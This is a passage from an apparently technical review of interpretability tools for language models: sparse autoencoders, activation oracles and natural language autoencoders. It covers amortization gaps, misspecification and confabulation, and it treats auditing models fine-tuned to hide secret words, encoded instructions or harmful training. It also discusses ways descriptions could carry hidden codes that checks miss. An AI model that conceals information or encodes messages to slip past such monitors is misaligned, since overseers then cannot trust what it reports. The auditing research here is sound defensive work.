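Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that amortization also causes several familiar defects of SAEs, including dead features, which never activate, and the splitting and absorption of concepts. To test this, they varied how much of the inference was amortized. The semi-amortized version started the search described above from the encoder's code. They also propose LocA-SAE, which sorts features into eight groups by how varied their triggering activations are, and gives each group its own encoder and its own limit on active features. The figures below come from a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes. The splitting score measures how much better two features detect a concept than one does. Lower is better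 in every column.

| Target model and SAE type | Inference | Reconstruction error | Dead features | Splitting | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Encoder only | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Encoder, then search | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia-160M | LocA-SAE | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | Encoder only | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
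| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | Encoder, then search | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The search reduced every defect, but some of the starting values look odd. A normalized reconstruction error of 1.499 usually means that the reconstruction was worse than a constant guess, so the encoder-only SAE on Pythia was probably poor and easy to improve. Absorption on Gemma also fell from 0.923 to exactly zero, which is surprising. LocA-SAE is perhaps more informative, because it had the fewest defects on Pythia without any per-input search.

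### Is the dictionary to blame?

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that an SAE's learned dictionary limits accuracy even when amortized inference is replaced by a separate search for feature strengths on each input. They built artificial activations from known concepts and tested on combinations of concepts withheld from training. With the true dictionary, the per-input search let a simple classifier detect a chosen concept with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 concepts. The same search on the dictionary an SAE had learned recovered the concepts hardly any better than the SAE's own encoder, and many of that dictionary's vectors pointed in the wrong directions.

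A wrong dictionary adds to the approximation gap because it limits the form the answer can take, and a better choice of strengths cannot repair that. This explains why O'Neill and colleagues' search helped with the true dictionary but not with the SAE's. Sun and colleagues' positive result does not contradict this finding, since they measured reconstruction and certain defects on real activations, where nobody knows the true features.

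Amortization may still be the original cause of the error. The abstract of the conference version of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes the amortization gap as the dominant source of error, while the longer text attributes the error to the dictionary. Both could be right, because an SAE learns its dictionary from the codes its encoder produces. Vafaii and colleagues note that errors in those codes can degrade the dictionary, which then limits what any search can find.

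More data helped only the method without an encoder. On a problem with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, about 1,000 training examples raised its correlation with the true concepts from about 0.5 to 0.98, while SAEs remained well behind with any amount of data. But with 10,000 concepts, the correlation for the method without an encoder fell to about 0.3, because it also failed to learn the dictionary. Removing the encoder gained little on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. Over eight text-classification tasks, a classifier averaged 95.8% accuracy with codes from the method without an encoder, 94.6% with SAE codes and 95.6% with the raw activations.

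Vafaii and colleagues report larger gains from BeFOND, which has no encoder and uses a different rule for learning the dictionary. With 524,000 features on the same layer of the same model, it matched Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs at detecting concepts after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the SAEs. It kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the SAEs mostly levelled off. Because BeFOND changes both the inference and the learning rule, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dropping amortized inference.

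### Measuring the gap for a verbalizer

An activation oracle is hard to test in this way, because nothing scores its answer to a new question. In an NLA, the reconstructor (AR) can score any text as a description of any activation. Let Z be the set of readable texts within the length limit. For an activation h, the amortization gap of the verbalizer (AV) is

$$\Delta(h)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\|h-AR(z)\|^2-\min_{z\in Z}\|h-AR(z)\|^2$$

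The minimum itself is the approximation gap, the error that remains with the best text. Nobody can try every text, but researchers could estimate the gap as follows:

1. Freeze the AR, and choose activations that neither part saw in training.
2. Have the AV write many descriptions of each activation, and record their average error.
3. Have a language model propose changes to the best description, keep any that lower the error, and continue until the error stops falling. Repeat from other starting texts.
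4. Throughout, reject texts that exceed the length limit or that a language model finds very improbable.
5. Subtract the lowest error from the average in step 2.

In the earlier FVE example, an average error of 0.24 gave an FVE of 0.70. If the search finds a description with an error of 0.16, FVE rises to 0.80. The amortization gap is then at least 0.08 and the approximation gap is at most 0.16, since a longer search might find a better description.

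A shorter version needs only the first two steps, since the average error of the AV's descriptions minus their lowest error is already a lower bound on the gap. Part of that difference is due to chance, because the AV samples its words at random, but a user could still benefit by generating several descriptions and keeping the one with the lowest error.

Both estimates depend on the AR. If a text contains the right information but the AR cannot use it, the loss still counts as an approximation gap. The AR also adapts to the AV's style during training, and Cremer and colleagues' results suggest this can matter a lot. On MNIST, simple bell curves came within 1.43 nats of the ceiling for a decoder trained with them, but fell 24.6 nats short for a decoder trained with a more flexible distribution. An AR trained only on the AV's descriptions may likewise give low scores to better descriptions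 written in a different style, which would make the AV look closer to optimal than it is. A stricter test would first retrain the AR on texts from several sources.

It is unclear whether anyone has published such a measurement for a verbalizer. The FVE figures that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report combine both gaps.

### Lower error and truer explanations

In the dictionary example, 0.6 of d₁ plus 0.8 of d₂ reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it uses two absent features in place of the one that is present. The sparsity penalty exposes this mistake. An NLA's loss has no equivalent penalty, so a false sentence can lower the reconstruction error if it moves the AR's output toward the activation.

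The SAE results also show that lower error does not always mean higher quality. In one test of semi-amortized inference in the Paper Notes summary, going from 5 to 50 search steps cut reconstruction error from 0.477 to 0.046, but absorption rose slightly, from 0.110 to 0.121. On Pythia, LocA-SAE had about five times the reconstruction error of the semi-amortized SAE and less than half the absorption.

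Searching over texts could make this problem worse. The AV has to describe every activation with the same weights, which makes it difficult to exploit a quirk of the AR that helps with only one activation. A separate search for each activation has no such restriction, so it may find wording that produces the right vector only because of such a quirk. The limit on improbable text would exclude gibberish but not fluent falsehoods. Anyone who measures the gap should therefore also check whether claims in the improved descriptions are true more often than those in the AV's originals.

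## What happens when the target model is unlike those the interpreter was trained on?

The amortization gap is an average over cases that resemble the training data. An interpreter can have a small gap on the model it learned from and still give worthless answers about another model, since nothing in training penalized those answers. Statisticians call this *misspecification*, or a *simulation gap*, meaning that the real data are impossible or extremely unlikely under the process that generated the training data. They can study it in problems simple enough to solve exactly.

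### The right answer to a wrong model

Let θ be an unknown quantity with prior N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An instrument measures θ with an error that also has variance 1, so x follows N(θ, 1). Multiplying the two densities gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid x)\;\propto\; e^{-\theta^2/2}\,e^{-(x-\theta)^2/2}\;\propto\; e^{-(\theta-x/2)^2}$$

This is N(x/2, 1/2), so the best estimate lies halfway between the prior mean and the reading.

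Now suppose the instrument reads 10. The formula gives N(5, 1/2), and so would a converged MCMC run. A network trained by neural posterior estimation might give something different. In the simulations x has a variance of 2, so 10 is about seven standard deviations from the mean, and only about one simulated value in 65 million falls outside ±8. Suppose two networks both give the exact posterior for every x between −8 and 8. Beyond that range, one continues the straight line for the posterior mean and returns N(5, 1/2) at x = 10. The other could return N(4, 1/2), N(4, 0.001), or anything else. A million training simulations would almost certainly include no case that distinguishes them.

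The exact calculation's answer, N(5, 1/2), is probably wrong too. A reading of 10 suggests that the assumptions about the prior or the instrument are wrong. If the instrument adds 8 to every reading, for example, θ is more likely to be near 1. But the exact calculation's error follows from assumptions that the user wrote down and can correct, while the network's error depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

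Less extreme readings can also cause failure. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, ran a version of this problem with ten unknowns and ten readings. Their standard network failed completely once the readings were all around 2, which is only 1.4 standard deviations from the average for each reading taken alone. The variance of its answer collapsed to zero, which wrongly indicated certainty.

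### How large are the errors, and can a user notice them?

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, measured the damage in five problems and proposed a warning test. Their inference network does not read the raw data. A *summary network* first compresses each dataset into a short vector z, and an extra training penalty pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard bell curve. When real data arrive, the user computes their summaries and compares them with the simulated ones, using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

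$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(\mathring z,\mathring z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(z,\mathring z)$$

Here z and z′ are summaries of simulated data, the ringed symbols are summaries of real data, and κ is a function that is large when two points are close together. The result is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. To set the alarm threshold, the user compares batches of simulated data with one another and picks a value that only 5% of the results exceed.

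The most telling experiment used a standard model of quick decisions, which is used to infer traits such as caution from reaction times. Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10% of the simulated reaction times with very fast guesses to imitate inattentive participants. The distance between the network's posterior and a reference MCMC posterior rose from 0.25 to 2.66. With very slow responses instead, it rose to only 0.55. The network and MCMC used the same wrong model, so this distance measures only the additional error from amortization. The test score rose in the same order, from 0.45 on clean data to 1.18 with slow responses and 2.68 with fast guesses.

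In the other experiments, the test almost always detected a tumor model that left out dying cells. Given five time series, it distinguished three faulty epidemic models from the correct one with near certainty; with only one, its detection rate ranged from 63% to 99.8%. It did not flag Germany's actual COVID-19 figures from March and April 2020.

The MMD score does not reliably indicate the size of the estimation error. In an experiment on handwriting style, Schmitt and colleagues trained on the digits 0 to 4 and tested on 5 to 9. The digit 9 had the highest MMD of the new digits, 5.70, but the lowest estimation error, 0.75. The digit 7 had an MMD of 3.79 and an error of 0.99.

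The test can also miss a fault. In a problem with two unknown averages, a summary network with two outputs detected a wrong prior but not a wrong noise level. A network with four outputs detected both faults, but the posterior became less accurate under the wrong noise level because the inference network also received the unfamiliar information. No test of this kind can detect a fault that leaves the distribution of readings unchanged. If the instrument in the first example were wired backwards, so that x followed N(−θ, 1), the readings would still follow N(0, 2), as in training, but every estimate would have the wrong sign.

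### Methods that try to stay accurate

Before making a network robust, one has to decide what it should return. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, distinguish three goals, which give very different answers for a reading of 10:

| What is wrong | Goal | Answer at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the reading is a freak | The assumed model's posterior | N(5, 1/2) |
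| The instrument adds 8 to every reading | The posterior for corrected data | N(1, 1/2) |
| θ really follows N(9, 1) | The posterior under a corrected prior | N(9.5, 1/2) |

The reading alone is not enough to tell which row applies. The simplest precaution is to deliberately corrupt some of the simulations so that training includes strange readings, though Kühmichel and colleagues note that this reduces accuracy somewhat. Many other methods correct each dataset separately, which gives up amortization, as *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* points out. Several recent methods keep amortization, each with its own assumptions.

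The ratio p(x|θ)p(θ)/p(θ|x) equals p(x), so it does not depend on θ. Mishra and colleagues replace the posterior in this ratio with the network's answer and penalize any variation with θ. If the network returns N(4, 1/2) at x = 10, the logarithm of the ratio is 2θ plus a constant, so the penalty is positive. If it returns N(5, 1/2), the terms in θ cancel and there is no penalty. Computing the penalty doesn't require the true θ, so training can include real data, and as few as four real observations helped. It does require the likelihood or a good approximation of it. The penalty also pushes the network only toward the assumed model's posterior, so it would still favor N(5, 1/2) even if the instrument adds 8.

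Elsemüller and colleagues tested *domain adaptation*, which trains the summary network to produce similar summaries for real and simulated data. This worked well when the simulator had left out noise, but could fail when the prior was wrong. In the example, if θ actually follows N(9, 1), readings near 10 are accurate and informative. Making their summaries resemble those of readings near 0 erases that information and pulls the answer towards the wrong prior.

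*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) instead estimates the mismatch from unlabelled real observations. It assumes that reality adds Gaussian noise to the simulator's output and learns how much. If real readings had a variance of 52 instead of 2, the method should attribute the extra 50 to noise. The posterior at x = 10 would then be about N(0.19, 0.98), almost the same as the prior, which is reasonable for such a noisy instrument. The method was stable with more than 100 observations. It assumes that the chosen error model is roughly right and that θ means the same thing in reality as in the simulator.

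Another approach gives the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power β below 1. With β = 0.1, the reading of 10 gives N(0.91, 0.91). *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (Sun, Nicholls and Lee, 2026) describes a single network trained to cover a range of β, so a user can see how much the answer depends on it. The network relies on learned approximations to the simulator's probabilities, and the user still has to choose β.

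O'Callaghan and colleagues compared several of these methods on four tasks, using a calibration score that is 0 for a well-calibrated network and negative for an overconfident one. Standard, domain-adapted and self-consistent networks all scored between −0.24 and −0.49. The version of their own method in which noise depends on θ scored between 0 and 0.19, so it was sometimes too cautious. These results are compatible with the good results of Mishra and colleagues, who measured closeness to the assumed model's posterior rather than coverage of the true θ, which O'Callaghan and colleagues measured. O'Callaghan and colleagues also had to give the self-consistent network a learned likelihood. They acknowledge that any method without labelled real data depends on an assumption about how reality differs from the simulator.

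### Fine-tuned copies of the same model

Fine-tuning the target is the mildest change for an interpreter of activations. The activations keep their length and largely their meaning, since fine-tuning mostly reuses what the neurons already did, as Shone and Dunlap found. Training a new interpreter for every fine-tuned copy would defeat much of the purpose of amortization.

Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles only on activations from the original models, then applied them to copies that they or others had fine-tuned to store or conceal information. The prompts did not state the answer in readable form, so an oracle that only recovered the prompt's text would usually fail.

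| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never says (Gemma 2 9B) | 21% | 4%, best earlier method that reads the model's internals |
| A hidden instruction, given to the model in encoded form (Llama 3.3 70B) | 59% | 52%, best earlier method that reads the model's internals |
| Facts about 100 invented people (three open models) | About 14% | About 5%, oracle without training |
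| The same facts (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 35% | About the same for every training mixture |
| The subject of a model's harmful fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5, a method tuned separately for each model |

The baselines for the secret word and the encoded instruction were variants of the *logit lens*, which applies a network's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which words they make most likely. On one of three secret-keeping tasks, a method without access to activations did better than the oracle. That method had the model complete a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is".

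The test on invented people is harder than it may seem. Each person had six attributes, such as a favorite food, and the fine-tuning data included 500 biographies and interviews per person. The oracle then received only activations from a prompt of the form "My name is" followed by the name. The fine-tuned models themselves answered open-ended questions correctly over 80% of the time, compared with the oracle's 14%, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when Karvonen and colleagues rephrased the questions to need a yes or no. The activations may therefore not have contained the facts in any stable form, in which case no interpreter could have scored 80%.

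The score of 2 out of 5 comes from a test on six models that the researchers fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. They gave the oracle the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models while both processed a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An agent based on GPT-5 read the oracle's descriptions, talked to both models and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but didn't notice anything wrong with the advice. Higher scores may not have been possible, because only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its subject.

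Natural language autoencoders have passed a similar test. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied verbalizers for four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, without further training, to copies of those models that hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions included the hidden word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Torrielli and colleagues also compared copies of the same model on identical text from prompts that ask for the hidden word. The descriptions included the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of these positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

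This control is important because some words appear in the descriptions whatever the target contains. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested copies of Qwen2.5-7B that each had a different target word, and "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of copies with other target words. A high hit rate for "book" would therefore be weak evidence that the interpreter had detected it.

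The oracles' answers also don't show which ones are guesses. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) asked four oracles to rate numerically their confidence about secret words, and the ratings carried no useful information. Scoring each word on a list of possible answers worked best. Without such a list, agreement among 20 sampled answers gave well-calibrated confidence estimates, but only after the researchers tuned the method on five known secret words. An auditor facing an unfamiliar kind of secret would have no such examples to tune on.

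Interpreters can read some new information from a fine-tuned copy, often better than earlier tools, but they miss much of it. The tests are also easier than a real audit, because each copy has one planted peculiarity and narrow fine-tuning tends to leave unusually clear traces in the activations. To reduce this effect, researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data for many copies, up to 90% of the data. But Karvonen and colleagues say that the full training of a real model changes it in much richer ways.

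### Models from other families

The two results that seem to show interpreters crossing from one model family to another both required training on the new target. *Meta-Models* trained Microsoft's phi-2 to read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, so "across families" means that the interpreter and the target came from different families. The interpreter did transfer to new questions. After training only on whether movie reviews were positive, it detected lying with about 75% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Adding training data on emotions and languages reduced this to about 50%. Each figure averages only two runs.

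The *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) likewise needs a new adapter trained for every target. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares several such systems, with small Qwen3 models as decoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, but trains them on about 166,000 short texts before testing. These are good demonstrations that a small model can learn to read a larger, unrelated one, but they do not test whether an interpreter works on an unrelated model it was not trained on. Such a test is usually impossible anyway because the models' activations differ in length.

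Tests on six language models with 1 to 3 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, give some idea of how much activations differ between models. Each comparison ran the same texts through two models, measured how similar each model's activations were for every pair of different texts, and correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation reached 0.91 between layers of two Llama models of different sizes. Between families it never exceeded 0.22, and averaged 0.05 to 0.11 over all pairs of layers. The similarity was weak but real, since none of 500 random reshufflings of the texts produced a value as high.

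A more practical test used 10,000 general texts to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then checked whether a classifier trained on one model still worked on the other. From the smaller Llama to the larger, a classifier for sports articles was 97% accurate, compared with 98.6% for one trained directly on the larger model. Between Gemma and Qwen, the sports classifier was 71% accurate, a classifier for toxic text was 64% accurate, and one for positive or negative opinions was no better than guessing. These results cover only small models, linear maps and one pair of families, so they show that transfer is difficult, not that it is impossible.

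### Would convergence solve the problem?

Some researchers expect differences between models to shrink. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and better, even when one learns from text and another from images. If they are right, an interpreter trained on one frontier model might need little adjustment for the next.

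There is some evidence that different models converge on similar representations. Arora and colleagues' neuron groups for the Dallas question matched Anthropic's categories from a different model. UAV's decoder add-on, trained with Llama as the target, worked as well for Qwen as one trained with Qwen, once Qwen had its own adapter. Apparently the skill of turning translated activations into answers is largely the same for both. But when Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity scores in 2026 for the values expected by chance, much of the apparent convergence disappeared. Sun and Toneva's comparison also suggested that the GPT-2 and Pythia families complete the same simple sentence in different ways.

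Even perfect convergence in this sense would not guarantee that an interpreter trained on one model works on another. Suppose model A represents "French" as (1, 0) and "formal" as (0, 1), while model B does the reverse. The similarities between texts are the same in both models, so the measure above would be at its maximum, but an interpreter trained on A would describe every French text in B as formal. The distribution of B's activations could also look normal, as it did with the backwards instrument.

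This mistake is easy to correct, because anyone with access to both models can run the same texts through them and learn the translation without labels. But a translation learned from ordinary text is reliable only for what the two models represent in ordinary text. If B has a concept that A lacks, the map will turn it into some combination of A's concepts, which an interpreter of A would then describe fluently. I expect convergence to help mainly with common concepts, where auditors need the least help.

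### Networks with known programs

Interpreters of weights face a larger gap between training and target models, because researchers usually have to manufacture the networks they train on. The gap is most extreme for a decompiler trained on networks compiled by Tracr. Tracr normally gives each program variable its own separate directions in the residual stream, so a reader can examine the variables one at a time. Training by gradient descent does not enforce this separation. It can spread one variable over many directions, let several variables share a direction, keep backup copies, and leave behind fragments that do nothing. A decompiler trained only on compiled networks has had no chance to learn these patterns.

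Methods that need no training can also behave differently on compiled and trained networks. ACDC recovered the built-in algorithms of compiled networks perfectly only when it patched with zeros, whereas Conmy and colleagues prefer patching with real activations in trained networks. Success on compiled networks therefore shows that a method can work when the answer is simple and cleanly laid out. Such tests are useful for finding bugs in the method but provide little evidence about its accuracy on other networks.

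Networks that researchers train themselves and then label are closer to real target models, but even with these, a change in how the networks were produced was enough to make Goel and colleagues' two interpreters useless on each other's tasks. The change from a transformer with 2,000 weights and a planted defect to a large language model with an unplanned one is far greater, so no published accuracy on the small networks can be assumed to hold for the large model.

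### Why frontier models are the hard case

New abilities cause the most basic difficulty. An interpreter can give only answers that its training made available, so if the newest model does something no earlier model did, the correct description may have negligible probability under the interpreter's prior. The interpreter will then probably give the nearest familiar description. In a small example of this, Claude answered "CIFAR-10" for networks trained on pictures of fast food.

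Outside researchers usually don't know what data a frontier model learned from or how its developer fine-tuned it, so they can't build a realistic set of networks to train the interpreter on or judge how much the networks they use differ from the target model. The developer is in a better position, since it has the model's earlier versions and knows how each one differs from the last.

The scarcity of comparable models makes it harder to detect when a target model is unlike the training models, as well as to train the interpreter. A researcher can collect millions of activations from one model, but they count as a single sample when testing whether that model belongs to the population the interpreter was trained on. Schmitt and colleagues' test was weakest at a sample size of one.

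Developers can avoid part of the problem by training an interpreter on the frontier model itself, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Claude Haiku 3.5. The interpreter then learns from the right model's activations, but its training questions still come from situations in which somebody knew the answer, so it still expects answers like those. It may have seen many examples of the model playing a pirate, for instance, but none of the model concealing a plan of its own. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also cites evidence that interpreters often report their own knowledge instead of the target's. This error would be hardest to notice when nobody knows what the target has learned.

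### Could the warning tests work on activations?

Schmitt and colleagues' test needs only vectors from two sources, so adapting it would be straightforward:

1. Run a fixed set of texts through the model the interpreter trained on, pass the activations to the interpreter, and record the interpreter's own internal vectors just before it answers. These serve as the summaries.
2. Do the same with the new target.
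3. Calculate the MMD between the two sets, and compare it with the values obtained from random halves of the first set.

With thousands of texts, however, such a test would probably flag every fine-tuned copy, including those the interpreter reads well, because a large sample makes even harmless differences statistically significant. A useful threshold would have to be based on the interpreter's accuracy. Researchers could measure the MMD for many copies with known secrets and find the distance at which the interpreter begins to fail. The handwriting results suggest that MMD would be only loosely related to accuracy.

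The shift can also be what an auditor is looking for. A copy that hides the word "moon" differs from the original partly because its activations now carry "moon". Domain adaptation, which makes the new activations look like the old ones, could remove this evidence along with the mismatch. Elsemüller and colleagues found the same failure when the prior was wrong. It would be safer to use the distance as a warning and leave the activations unchanged.

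A natural language autoencoder can be checked on a new target by having its reconstructor rebuild each activation from the description. If the error is much higher than on the original target, the descriptions are leaving out something they used to capture. A low error is weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because a verbalizer and reconstructor that were trained together could share the same mistake. In model B, where the directions for "French" and "formal" are swapped, the verbalizer would describe the "French" direction as "formal" and the reconstructor would turn that description back into the same direction, so the error would stay low. Schmitt and colleagues similarly warn that posteriors from a wrong model can look legitimate, which makes checks based on the posterior itself unreliable.

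Researchers already commonly flag strange inputs by measuring how unusual a network's activations are. It is unclear whether anyone has systematically tested using such a measure to decide when to distrust a learned interpreter. The fine-tuned copies with known secret words would be a good place to start, because they allow a direct comparison between the measure's score and the interpreter's actual errors.

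## How can one tell what was read from the target from what the interpreter made up?

A learned interpreter writes fluently even when the activation does not support what it writes. A specific claim that neither the activation nor its context supports is called a *confabulation*. Statisticians have a milder version of this problem, because a trained inference network returns a distribution for any data, but they have a standard test of whether to trust that distribution.

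### The rank test

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that needs only a simulator and a method that can produce random draws from its posterior:

1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior and simulate data x from it.
2. Give x to the method and take L random draws from its answer.
3. Count how many of these draws are smaller than θ*. This count, the *rank*, lies between 0 and L.
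4. Repeat many times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the method is correct, all L + 1 ranks are equally common. For a given x, the true value θ* is itself a random draw from the posterior, and a correct method's L draws come from the same distribution, so θ* is equally likely to land in any position among them. If the method is overconfident, θ* often falls outside the range of the draws, and the ranks pile up at both ends. The ranks pile up in the middle if the draws are too spread out.

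A method that ignores x and draws from the prior also passes. The true value came from the prior too, so the L + 1 numbers are again interchangeable.

An interpreter can be perfectly calibrated without reading anything from the target. For example, suppose a language model hides one word, which the experimenter drew with equal probability from a list of 20. An interpreter that ignores the activation and gives every word a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, because each word is right in 5% of trials over the long run, but its answers don't help identify the hidden word.

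When the secret is a word, some draws may tie with it in the ranking. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) breaks such ties at random. If the secret is word 12 and the nine draws are 3, 17, 12, 8, 5, 19, 12, 1 and 14, then four draws are lower and two tie, so the rank is 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability. The ranks are evenly distributed for the lazy interpreter, and also for a perfect interpreter, whose nine draws all match the secret and therefore tie.

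Modrák and colleagues fix this by ranking a quantity that depends on the data as well as on θ, such as the likelihood p(x|θ). Suppose the activation shows one of 20 patterns: the true word's own pattern with probability 0.81, and each of the others with probability 0.01. The correct answer to the "moon" pattern is then 81% for "moon" and 1% for every other word. Take one draw from the interpreter and check whether the true word or the drawn word has the higher likelihood. If the interpreter is correct, the true word wins half the time, with ties split evenly. Against the lazy interpreter it wins 88% of the time:

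$$0.81\times 0.95+\tfrac12\,(0.81\times 0.05+0.19\times 0.95)=0.88$$

Nobody can write down the likelihood of a real activation given a secret word. A simpler check is to average −log q for the right answer, which is also the interpreter's training loss. The average is 3.00 nats for the lazy interpreter and 1.05 for the correct one. This check still requires cases where the experimenter knows the answer.

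The lazy interpreter is a realistic concern. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, asked the published oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. The numbers 10 and 12 came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. They did not check whether the correct answer ranked high among the oracle's alternatives.

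Sampling several answers helps with random errors. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Checking for agreement does not catch consistent errors, such as those of an oracle that answers "10" every time.

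### Claims checked against the text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not attach probabilities to what it writes, so researchers split its descriptions into single claims and check each against the text the target was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. About 64% of the claims about a text's theme were judged correct, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% about finer details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, when the target processed a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage does not mention.

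Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two partial signs that a claim is true. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. They also deleted one claim at a time and had the reconstructor rebuild the activation from the rest. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Recurrence can also mislead, because a verbalizer's stock phrases recur whatever the activation contains.

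These checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can verify by reading it. An auditor wants to know about the model's plans and suspicions, and claims about those can't be checked against the text. Their error rate could be lower or higher.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found more confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. This standard is strict, because a correct claim about what the model is about to write counts as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three models, unsupported claims and writing errors became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

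The descriptions nevertheless became more informative. Lek and colleagues gave a separate language model only the description and a question about the source text. For comparison, they gave it the description of a closely related text for which the correct answer was different, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" instead of "Alice lent Bob a book". The right description's advantage over the substitute, measured in the log-probability of the correct answer, grew from about 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats.

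One example suggests how a description can become more useful to the reconstructor while becoming less true. The source text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. The NLA correctly conveyed that the sentence was giving someone's real name, but it supplied three different invented names. A name of roughly the right kind may help the reconstructor more than no name.

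The training reward can also overlook true information. The reconstructor has to commit to a single vector of length 1, so its lowest possible error depends only on μ, the average of all the activations that fit the description z:

$$\min_{\|u\|=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|h-u\|^2\mid z\big]=2-2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). With no description, the reconstructor's best prediction is the average, zero. The true description "horizontal" eliminates two candidates, but the average of the other two is still zero, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it. Flow-NLA, an alternative from Lek and colleagues, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the noisy copy lies midway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal" now shows which of the two is correct. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in information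 and slowed the growth in confabulation. It still rewards descriptions for helping to predict the activation, so it can reward false ones.

### Nearly the same reconstruction from false descriptions

In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers started NLA training with false statements loosely related to each text, written by Claude, instead of Claude's usual summaries. They then continued with the usual reinforcement learning. Another Claude model judged whether the resulting claims were true of the text and could give partial credit.

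| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (FVE) before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This is partly because both versions usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA started from only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that a reconstructor can learn to decode.

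Reinforcement learning did remove text that carried no information. When the researchers ended every starting description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It could not help to identify an activation because it was always the same, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a false statement can help if it changes with the input. The Carthage experiment used a small model and little data, and even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the numbers may not apply to frontier models.

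Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information was not in the exact wording. This test cannot detect a code made of false statements, because a false statement such as "the text describes a book" remains false, and equally useful to the reconstructor, when it is translated faithfully.

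### An older case of smuggled answers

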